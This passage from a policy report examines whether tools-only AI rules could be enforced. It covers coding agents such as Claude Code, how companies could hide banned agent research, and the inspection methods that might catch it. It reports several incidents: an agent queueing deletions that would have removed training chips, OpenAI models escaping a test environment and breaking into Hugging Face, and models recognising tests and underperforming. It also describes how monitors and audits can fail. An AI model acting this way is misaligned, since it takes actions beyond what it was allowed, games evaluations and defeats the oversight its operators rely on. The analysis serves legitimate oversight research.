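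Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Their design could therefore support a ban on agents or make agents safer to permit. In 2025 it was still a research plan.

### The main objection

Agents are more useful than tools, so companies would have a strong reason to break a tools-only rule, and they could easily do so by turning a tool into an agent.

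Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" usefulness under a tools-only rule, because powerful tools would let existing physicists and doctors work much faster. He accepts that some cures would come later and considers this a real loss, but thinks humanity can wait until someone can build more autonomous systems safely. Bengio and colleagues add that a system can propose hypotheses and experiments without being an agent.

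These replies are more convincing for medicine, where laboratory work and trials take years anyway, than for software. A programmer who must approve every step cannot leave a large job running overnight. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who let its coding product work without routine approvals submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. These customers had chosen the setting, so they may already have been more productive, and more code changes do not always mean more useful software. Still, many companies would be reluctant to give up even a gain half that size.

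The ease of converting a tool into an autonomous system is harder to address. Aguirre concedes that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan badly over long periods, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. He also counts a system as passive only if it would remain so "even under modest modification", so a regulator would have to judge what a model could become as well as how its maker sells it. A strict reading would exclude most capable language models, because a programmer can make almost any of them autonomous by adding a simple harness.

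### What coding products do in late 2026

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can read a codebase, write a plan, edit the code, and run tests and other commands on the programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, recommends settings for "long unattended runs" and explains how to stop the model from starting more assistant agents than a task needs. It also warns that the model sometimes stops before finishing.

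OpenAI sells a rival product, Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name can install and test software by itself and operate ordinary programs through the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* documentation includes guides to running jobs in the background and using several agents at once. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how Devin, Cognition's coding agent, can watch a team's chat channel and start on a problem without anyone asking.

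Teams of agents can take on much larger jobs. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini used 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents wrote 100,000 lines for about $20,000, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had known since 1995 that the theorem was true, but had expected that writing out every step in a form a computer could check would take years. Dozens of agents did it in 11 days under one researcher, using a harness based on Claude Code. Anthropic says the mathematical guidance consisted of occasional instructions, such as which part to finish soon.

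Two months later the company repeated the exercise without a researcher directing the work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours by dividing up the tasks and sharing notes through a database.

The second run was easier in some ways. Staff gave the agents 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with 47 smaller results from the September proof. Mathematics also suits this kind of teamwork unusually well, because a computer can immediately check whether a step is correct. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "in their infancy" and says that agents have trouble working together as equals when nobody is clearly in charge. Even so, 1,000 agents working for more than a day without human direction are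 very different from a tool that suggests the next line of code.

### Four rules applied to Claude Code

In March 2025 Aguirre listed "advanced coding assistants" as examples of tools. Claude Code running Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model from November 2026, now seems strong in all three of his properties, which are autonomy, intelligence and generality. It can work alone for hours, and it matches or beats experts at much programming and mathematics. It is also general, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Under Aguirre's plan, the model would need government approval before training.

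A legislature could write a tools-only rule in at least four ways. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, none of them depends on the developer's purpose. Whether Claude Code would be legal depends less on which one the legislature chooses than on how strictly it writes it:

| What the rule limits | A looser version | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A cap on computing power: depends on the model's training total | No general model at expert level: banned |
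| Training method | No training through live actions in the outside world: legal if Anthropic trains only in closed test environments | No reinforcement learning: banned |
| Running time without approval | Up to eight hours: legal for most jobs, but not for the November proof | Approval of every edit and command: legal only in manual mode |
| Permitted actions | Anything inside a sealed computer environment: legal with restrictions, and so was the November proof | Text suggestions only: banned |

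A ban on general models that match human experts would cover the leading coding products. OpenAI would struggle to argue that its own model is exempt, because it told reporters that GPT-6 Astra probably marks the start of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Companies could still sell assistants that ran on weaker models.

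Limits on computing power are easier to measure but may not restrict the systems that matter. The November team wrote roughly 2 billion tokens (pieces of words) in 28.7 hours, or about 19,000 a second. Aguirre estimates how much computing GPT-4, a 2023 model, used per token. If the team's tokens each took the same amount, the whole team used about 10¹⁹ operations a second, a tenth of his limit. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because Fable 5.2 may need more or less computing per token and the agents also had to read each other's work. But 1,000 agents could plausibly work together without breaking a limit meant to prevent superintelligence. Better methods also let developers do more with the same computing power, so Aguirre expects governments may have to lower the limits over time.

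In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for results, and the model learns whatever behaviour earns the reward. Bengio and colleagues consider this a main source of dangerous goals. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to train GPT-6 Astra, and Aguirre wrote in 2025 that all the leading general models, including Anthropic's, had been trained heavily with it. A complete ban on reinforcement learning would therefore outlaw Claude Code's current models, even for a user who only wanted an explanation of an error message.

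A tools-only rule might still leave some agents legal. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model can also pick up human goals, including self-preservation, by imitating human writing. A rule that followed their reasoning would have to restrict training models to imitate human writing as well, and almost every chatbot on sale depends on that training.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews these actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. Auto mode is now the default for programmers who use the product directly, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user in a terminal can switch between the two modes by pressing Shift+Tab.

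If the law required a person to approve every step, the legal product and the banned one would have the same model, code and customers. The approvals might not achieve much either. Anthropic found that users accept 97 per cent of permission requests. In a study it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and testers working on somebody else's code may have been less careful than usual. But the refusal rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if testers had stopped reading them.

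People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. A law requiring approval of each plan might therefore improve oversight with fewer interruptions, but it would also let an agent work alone for hours once someone had approved the plan.

A time limit would need to count agents as well as hours. The November team had 1,000 agents for 28.7 hours, or up to 28,700 agent-hours, which is more than three years of continuous work for one agent. If a rule set an eight-hour limit but didn't limit the number of agents, a company could use a bigger team.

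A legislature could list what an AI system may do. It might allow reading files, editing code and running tests, but forbid sending messages, spending money or using the internet. This would reduce the harm the system could do, but it would still be an agent. In the November experiment, each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access, and could reach only Anthropic's model, the shared code and the team's database. Such a list would have allowed the whole project unless it also banned communication between agents.

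Such a list is also hard to write for a programming product, because a system that can run code can do nearly anything the computer allows. Many Claude Code users have approved all commands that start a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as approving every command. A legislature could close this gap by forbidding the system to run code at all, but Claude Code could then only suggest text and could not test its own work, even in manual mode.

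### Where a rule would leave room for cover

Under the strictest versions of the rule, such as one that allowed only text suggestions from weak models, a company that trained expert-level systems on long projects would have no lawful product to explain the work. It would have to invent one, as Al Hakam's managers did. Under a very loose rule, the company would have little need for cover because it could openly build most of what it wanted.

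A permitted product is practical cover for banned work when the banned work is valuable and both need nearly the same model, staff and computers. A rule requiring step-by-step approval is the clearest example, because a company would have to develop almost all of the banned agent to sell the permitted coding assistant.

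## Whether a coding-assistant business could hide work on autonomous agents

Suppose a law permits coding assistants as long as a person approves every file change and command, but bans anyone from building or running an autonomous general agent, even in private. A company sells a popular assistant and runs it on 20,000 AI chips, and an inspector suspects that some of the company's researchers are also developing a banned agent.

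A coding-assistant company could probably hide early research on autonomous agents, which needs few chips and looks like ordinary product development. It would have more trouble keeping a long project secret if many employees knew its purpose. A large training run would be easy to notice, but it would be hard to tell whether the run was for prohibited work, because the company would also need such runs for its lawful product.

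### What the lawful and the banned work would share

The engineers who can build a good assistant are largely the same people who could build a banned agent. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for the most advanced AI. Any company selling coding assistants has a good reason to hire from this group, whereas a feed factory would have to explain why it employed weapons scientists.

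Work on autonomous agents would use the same chips as work on a coding assistant. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large data centres from satellite images and building permits, notes that companies may use one site to experiment on, train and deploy models. 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a building could leave the group "in the dark about who uses it".

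Both projects would also start from the same kind of model and train it on similar tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, drew on interviews with 18 people at AI companies and the firms that supply their training tasks. In a typical programming task, the model receives faulty software and tries to repair it. Automatic tests then check the result, and training reinforces the approaches that passed. A model trained this way can fix faults whether or not a person approves each step.

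The software that lets a model use tools is just as general. Anthropic renamed the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK because programmers can use it for "building AI agents beyond coding tasks".

AI companies also use models that their customers never see. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model internally before releasing it, or never release it. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear opinion in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One researcher predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and use it to make cheaper ones for sale. If that became normal, a powerful unreleased model would be very weak evidence that a company was hiding prohibited work.

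Coding assistants already work close to the systems that train models. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of chips from training jobs, but an automatic check stopped it. An inspector should therefore expect to find a coding assistant with access to training systems, even at a company that obeys the law.

### What would differ

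The differences are mostly in how the company uses these shared resources, and each has a possible innocent explanation:

| Evidence | The permitted assistant | A banned agent | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Programming jobs with pauses for approval | Long jobs across email, spreadsheets and websites | The company plans an office assistant that also asks for approval |
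| Test runs | Someone approves each step | The model works for hours alone | Engineers want to know what happens if the approval system fails |
| Unreleased models | The next version for sale | A much stronger model that never goes on sale | The model costs too much to run for customers |
| Computing for running models | Use follows customers' working hours | Heavy use that no customer ordered | Employees use the assistant to write the company's own code |

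Training tasks may be the most useful evidence because companies often buy them from outsiders. Suppliers build working copies of programs such as Excel or Slack for models to practise on. Barber and Denain report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, a good copy of a complex product around $300,000, and each task usually $200 to $2,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. If a company that sold only a programming assistant had bought copies of accounting and travel-booking software, an inspector could reasonably ask why.

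A lack of such invoices would prove little, because companies increasingly build the tasks themselves, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and to keep their plans from competitors. Programming tasks are also becoming broader, with models using project-planning software as a human engineer would.

The length of the training tasks is a better clue than their subject. If a person must approve every command, the company gains little from training a model to work alone for a day. But a model that can plan a day's work may also give better advice about the next step. Long tasks would therefore justify questioning the company, but not accusing it.

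### Inputs too large for the output

At Al Hakam, inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium than it could account for. An inspector could try a similar check on a hypothetical coding-assistant company by comparing how much computing its chips could have done in a month with how much it recorded.

Suppose each of the 20,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. In practice the company achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the month's total is:

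20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

If the accounts have an error of 5 per cent, the inspector could fail to notice about 10²⁴ missing operations, which is roughly what 1,000 of the chips perform in a month.

Such an error would be easy to make. If the chips had run at 42 per cent of their top speed instead of 40, the total would be 5 per cent higher. Growth medium is easier to check because an inspector can weigh what is left in the drum. Unused chip time leaves nothing behind, so the inspector has to rely on records or measurements made at the time.

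### How little computing research can take

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much computing researchers had used to develop better AI methods. Barnett listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Pretraining is the main stage in which a language model learns from text. For each innovation, Barnett read the original paper and, where it gave enough detail, added up the operations in all its experiments.

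About half of the innovations took 10²¹ operations or fewer, roughly what OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. Nine took almost none. Most of these were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers could test them without training a whole model, although some tests needed many chips for a short time. Barnett found that a hardware limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half of the innovations.

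The 5 per cent error in the example is a thousand times larger than an experiment of 10²¹ operations. The inspector would need accounts accurate to about one part in 20,000 to notice one such experiment. Barnett's figures for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 chips could perform in six weeks.

The same balance would work much better against large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in several proposed AI agreements. The strictest agreement would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or training an existing one further with more than 10²³. The loosest limit for a new model is 10²⁷, also the figure in Aguirre's plan.

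| Work | Operations | Time it would take 1,000 of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| An innovation in the less demanding half of Barnett's list | 10²¹ at most | 42 minutes at most |
| Further training of an existing model, at the strictest limit | 10²³ | 3 days |
| The most demanding innovation in Barnett's list | 3.9 × 10²³ | 11 days |
| Training a new model, at the strictest limit | 10²⁴ | 29 days |
| Training a new model, at the loosest limit | 10²⁷ | 79 years |

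A company could not hide a training run of 10²⁷ operations within a 5 per cent accounting error, but it could hide a great deal of research. It could also hide the work of turning an existing model into a better agent, if that took only a few days of further training.

Barnett's figures must understate the computing that researchers used, because published papers rarely describe failed experiments. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of chips and might have managed with fewer. Barnett also counted only the first paper on each innovation, not later work to confirm that it helped larger models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep many of their methods secret, and those may have taken more computing to develop.

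The study also covers only pretraining. Much of the work on an agent would come afterwards, when developers teach the pretrained model to use tools and complete long tasks. Barnett suggests that research on this later stage may need less computing power, but expects that to change as companies spend more on it.

Research may also be getting harder to hide. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which would take up the entire monthly error in the example. But the trend describes researchers who were free to use more chips each year, and a group that needed to stay hidden would have a strong reason to use less computing.

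High research spending would not be very suspicious by itself, because a company in this industry may spend far more on research than its current product seems to need. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. An inspector would do better to look for stated purposes that make no sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

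### The product, the owners and the site

A coding assistant would be much better cover than Al Hakam's biopesticide, because it works and customers want it. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Its study of Claude Code use covered about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people. Customers can confirm that they use the product and find it worth paying for. An inspector who tested whether the hypothetical company's assistant worked would learn nothing about a second project.

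Customer demand might provide another kind of evidence. The assumed law would require customers to approve every step, which many of them dislike. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ran research agents overnight and reviewed their work in the morning. The law would ban both practices, so a coding-assistant company would know that it had customers for a product it could not sell. This would give it a motive to research autonomy, perhaps in the hope that the law will change, but the motive is only weak evidence that it is doing so.

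Unusual ownership helped expose programs that used separate companies, as South Africa's did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* argues that front companies leave traces even when they forge documents and launder money, because they still have to use lawful systems of trade and finance. The hypothetical company would not need a front, since its lawful business already buys everything the banned project requires. Company registers would help mainly if the company moved the work to another firm or rented chips in someone else's name. Even then, a secret rental might not stand out, because AI companies and data-centre owners sometimes keep ordinary rental deals secret for commercial reasons.

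The company is also unlikely to need an unusual site if it runs the banned work on its declared chips, because the work would only add jobs to machines that are already busy.

A separate site would be easier to find if it were large. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. They rely heavily on one public analysis for that threshold, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Inspectors cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

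Sales of AI chips leave records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. This makes it harder to buy tens of thousands secretly, but hundreds of thousands or more still have no known owner.

### People who talk

Insiders who revealed what they knew did the most damage to several of the historical programs, and an AI company would face the same risk. Pasechnik defected 15 years after the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, and he had to leave his country to speak freely. An AI researcher can resign and join a competitor, which would have a commercial reason to report an illegal project.

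*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87 per cent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

But half of those first reports went to someone inside the organisation, who might already have known about the project. At least 57 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Among the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was three years. Claude Code and its competitors went from suggesting code to managing large teams of agents in less than three years.

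The sample also makes whistleblowing look more reliable than it is. Beri and Baker chose cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so the sample could not include wrongdoing that nobody exposed.

Employees can also only report violations they recognise. At Biopreparat, staff who saw plague laboratories could believe they were working on defence. An engineer who improves a model's planning may think the work is for the coding assistant, and may be right. Clear legal definitions would help, because an employee is more likely to report a model that ran for eight hours without approval than one that seemed too independent.

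### Why concealment might still fail

Research on a few chips may not produce a useful agent. Scher cites reports from AI developers that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger models. The company would therefore have to test its best ideas at a larger scale, and those tests would be harder to hide.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that some of the most valuable ideas also bring much smaller benefits in small models. An earlier study estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced its improvements with older methods, and measured how much more computing it needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten.

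Most of the gain they could explain came from two changes that become more valuable as models grow. The larger one was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their largest model had only about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so their figures for modern systems are extrapolations.

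The transformer is also on Barnett's list. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips, so a secret group could have run the experiments. But without far more computing power, the group would have missed most of the benefit.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the results. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. If so, people with only a few chips might find different methods that work well at a small scale. Nobody has tested this on a large group of researchers, so the need for scale is a real obstacle now but may not be permanent.

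A large training run would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take nearly half of the company's computing for a month, too much to explain as an accounting error. But the company could declare the run and say it was training the next version of its assistant. That could be true, and the banned work might start only when researchers trained the finished model for a few more days. A large run would therefore be strong evidence of banned work at a company with no permitted reason to train large models, but much weaker evidence at one that sells coding assistants.

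The company could not sell the banned agent openly, so it would have much less reason to build it. It would risk prosecution and the loss of a good business for a product it had to hide from customers and most investors. Scher informally estimates that a ban backed by criminal penalties would cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

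An agent could still be valuable without sales if the company used it to write software or improve its other models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies have strong reasons to use their most capable systems internally for such work. A government might also protect or pay the company, as governments did in the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs. The company would then have little to fear from domestic prosecutors and would not need to profit from the agent.

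### If AI systems do the research

Secret programs have often needed many people, each of them a possible witness. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Even Al Hakam had about 60 staff while it was making weapons agents.

AI companies want to automate much of their own research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Scher warns that once AI systems are good enough at research, a secret project will need computing power but no longer need human experts.

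To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that each person who understands the project has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it each year. This figure is invented.

| People who know | Chance of a report within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98 per cent | Almost certain |
| 20 | 33 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 5 | 10 per cent | 26 per cent |

In reality, people influence one another. Five executives who planned the project together may each be less likely to report it than an engineer who discovers it by accident, so the true chance that someone in a small group reports it could be lower still. Automation would also remove the people who might have resigned and taken the secret to a competitor. Financial and personnel records would be less useful for detecting the project, because a project with few human researchers needs no unusual hiring.

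To gain this advantage, however, the company would already need an AI system that could do research with little supervision, which is very close to what the assumed law bans. If the law took effect before such systems existed, the company would need human experts to build the first one, but if it took effect afterwards, the company might only have to keep a model that it should have deleted or restricted.

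AI systems doing research would need chips to run and to carry out their experiments. They might find better methods quickly, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that better methods may not produce much stronger models without more computing for training. If the company or an outside body kept the systems' written reasoning, code and commands, these could also provide a fuller record than human researchers leave. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees closely.

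Some people would still have to know something about the hidden work. Engineers who keep the data centre running could notice that 1,000 chips were busy every night with work no customer had ordered, even if nobody had told them what it was for.

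## How inspectors could check a company that sells coding assistants

No government has an inspectorate for AI research, but researchers have begun to work out what one could do. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on AI research. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that inspectors already know about, and five concern the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

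Scher's list covers research bans in general, not a tools-only rule. It assumes an international halt that would let companies such as OpenAI keep running their existing models but not develop better ones, and it doesn't specify exactly which research would be banned. Any unexplained improvement in a company's models would be suspicious under such a halt. But the law assumed in the previous section lets a company improve its coding assistant as much as it likes, as long as a person approves each step. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the improvements were for, which is harder.

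### Whistleblowers and resident auditors

An employee who knows the purpose of a project can reveal it to inspectors, who cannot learn it from chips and invoices. Scher suggests secure, anonymous reporting channels and rewards, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reporting financial misconduct. That program pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, an employee whose report led to a $100 million fine against the coding-assistant company could receive $10 million to $30 million. Even that might not persuade a senior researcher who owns a lot of company shares to come forward.

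A government could set up a whistleblower program now, because it needs no new technology. The main weakness is that inspectors cannot know whether anyone will come forward, so a year without reports is poor evidence that the company is obeying the law. An engineer could also mistake lawful work on long tasks for a violation, so inspectors would need logs or documents to confirm a report.

Resident auditors would work inside the company full time. They could attend meetings, read experiment logs and ask why a training job had no pauses for approval. They would also learn what ordinary work looks like, as UN monitors living in Iraq did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

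Arms control offers another precedent. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. They watched every lorry that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Auditors at an AI company could not rely on watching what leaves the site, because a banned agent could do all its work inside the data centre.

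*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two small trials of the idea at AI companies. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that could cause the system to mislabel agents' activity and fail to check it. Someone testing a copy of the model from outside would have had little chance of noticing that weakness.

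The second trial followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's internal models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

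Both companies had invited the auditors. A company with something to hide would have more reason to limit what auditors saw, so inspectors enforcing a ban would need a legal right of access. They would also need far more people, since few organisations are qualified to do this work.

### Reviewing code and training runs

Scher thinks automated methods would be the best way to monitor a known company. In an automated code review, an AI model would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report nothing except possible violations. At a company that sells coding assistants, it might look for software that runs a model unattended, or for training tasks that reward a model for working without approval.

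Programmers already use AI code reviewers, such as Claude Code Review and Cursor's Bugbot, to find bugs. Adapting one to look for violations seems feasible. It would be harder to prove to an outsider that the reviewer had been given all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was competent and honest. The companies that make the best AI reviewers may also be the ones that inspectors most want to check.

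Inspectors could pay special attention to large training runs. A secret group might test a new method on a few hidden chips, then need the company's main data centre to use it at full scale. Inspectors could look for the method in the code submitted for that run. An undeclared method would be a strong clue under a research halt, but under the assumed law it would usually have an innocent explanation, since the company may invent better ways to train its assistant.

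The training tasks would be more informative. Scher's list builds on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft's notes suggest that inspectors examine training data for signs that a developer is preparing a model for an especially dangerous task, such as automating AI research. The draft cites the START I treaty as a precedent for supervised tests. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

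Reading the data is useful only if inspectors know that the company trained the model on it. Researchers have proposed ways to prove this, but Scher does not consider them ready. Until they are, inspectors would have to watch the training run or rely partly on the company's account.

### Watching and testing the models

Inspectors could also monitor inference, or what models do when they run. Automated classifiers would scan the instructions a model receives, the commands it issues and the text it produces. Many AI companies already use classifiers to catch customers who break their rules. Scher expects it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list of forbidden uses, but very hard to prove to outsiders that the classifiers cover every model and chip. The weaknesses METR found at Anthropic support this, because Anthropic had a strong reason to want its monitoring to work.

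The assumed law would give inspectors a simpler test than most research bans do. They could compare the commands a model ran with the record of human approvals. If a model had issued 10,000 commands overnight without human approval, the inspectors would not need to guess at its purpose. They would still need to know that the records were complete, and a model can run on so few chips that even a small gap in coverage would matter.

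Independent testing is the most familiar method. Outside organisations already test many models before release, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use independent evaluators. A test could show whether the company's model can work alone for a day if someone removes the approval step. But the model behind a lawful assistant could probably do this too, so a positive result would not prove a violation. Testers also cannot test a model the company has not disclosed to them.

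Models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. During a test, a model might ask for approval that it would not ask for in ordinary use, or perform worse than it could. Scher adds that nobody can yet establish a firm upper limit on what a model can do, and treats test results as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives models' ability to recognize tests as one reason for evaluators to work inside companies. It also argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but its point about timing is sound. An inspector looking for a banned agent would learn more from months of ordinary work logs than from a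 test the week before a product launch.

### Checks on declared chips

Chip-use verification could show whether the company had given inspectors a truthful account of what its chips were doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each largely independent of the others. Three come from people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three come from hardware:

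| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Gives the most detailed view | Inspectors must trust the suppliers, and some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
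| External sensors | Meters measure power use, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Inspectors need separate secure computers, and some technical problems remain unsolved |

Baker and colleagues believe each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that determined violators could probably get around the hardware layers until research on those layers advances. They designed the system for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Much of the early research on a banned agent would use less computing than that.

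*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could combine such evidence. The company would keep a register of every job its chips ran. Inspectors would repeat some of those jobs on computers that both sides trusted, to check that the register was accurate. They would then add up the unexplained chip time and assess whether it was enough for a violation.

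Repeating jobs is more useful when the company has misdescribed many of them. If it declares 1,000 jobs in a month, 10 of them falsely, and inspectors choose 100 at random, they have about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. If only one entry is false, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore better at exposing a large, continuing project than at exposing a short experiment.

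Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could answer customers' questions efficiently but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. A coding-assistant company could run most of its service this way, leaving inspectors to concentrate on the chips it uses for training. Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code, but it would not stop someone from running a finished agent inside one group.

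Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of their methods needed years of research. There has been some progress since. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap that would capture a data centre's traffic for later checking. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip. The readings revealed nearly all the undeclared training, but the method only works if inspectors start with a complete and honest recording of the permitted work.

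Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, the company's 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably. Inspectors could probably also combine alarms from chips doing the same job. But a method that works well on one chip may be impractical in a large data centre.

Kimpson's method also distinguishes training from inference, and the assumed law allows both. An agent working without approval would use the chips in much the same way as an assistant serving customers. Chip-use verification could show that a job differed from what the company had declared, but inspectors would still need code, logs or witnesses to learn whether it was illegal.

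### The search for undeclared chips

None of these checks would reveal chips that inspectors did not know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because a hidden group could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight leading chips, which is enough for some useful research.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory so that inspectors don't have to rely on finding buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory, visit data centres to count the declared ones, and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. New chips could also help confirm their location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. An attacker who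 stole a chip's secret key could fake its location, so this method would require better security than many chips now have.

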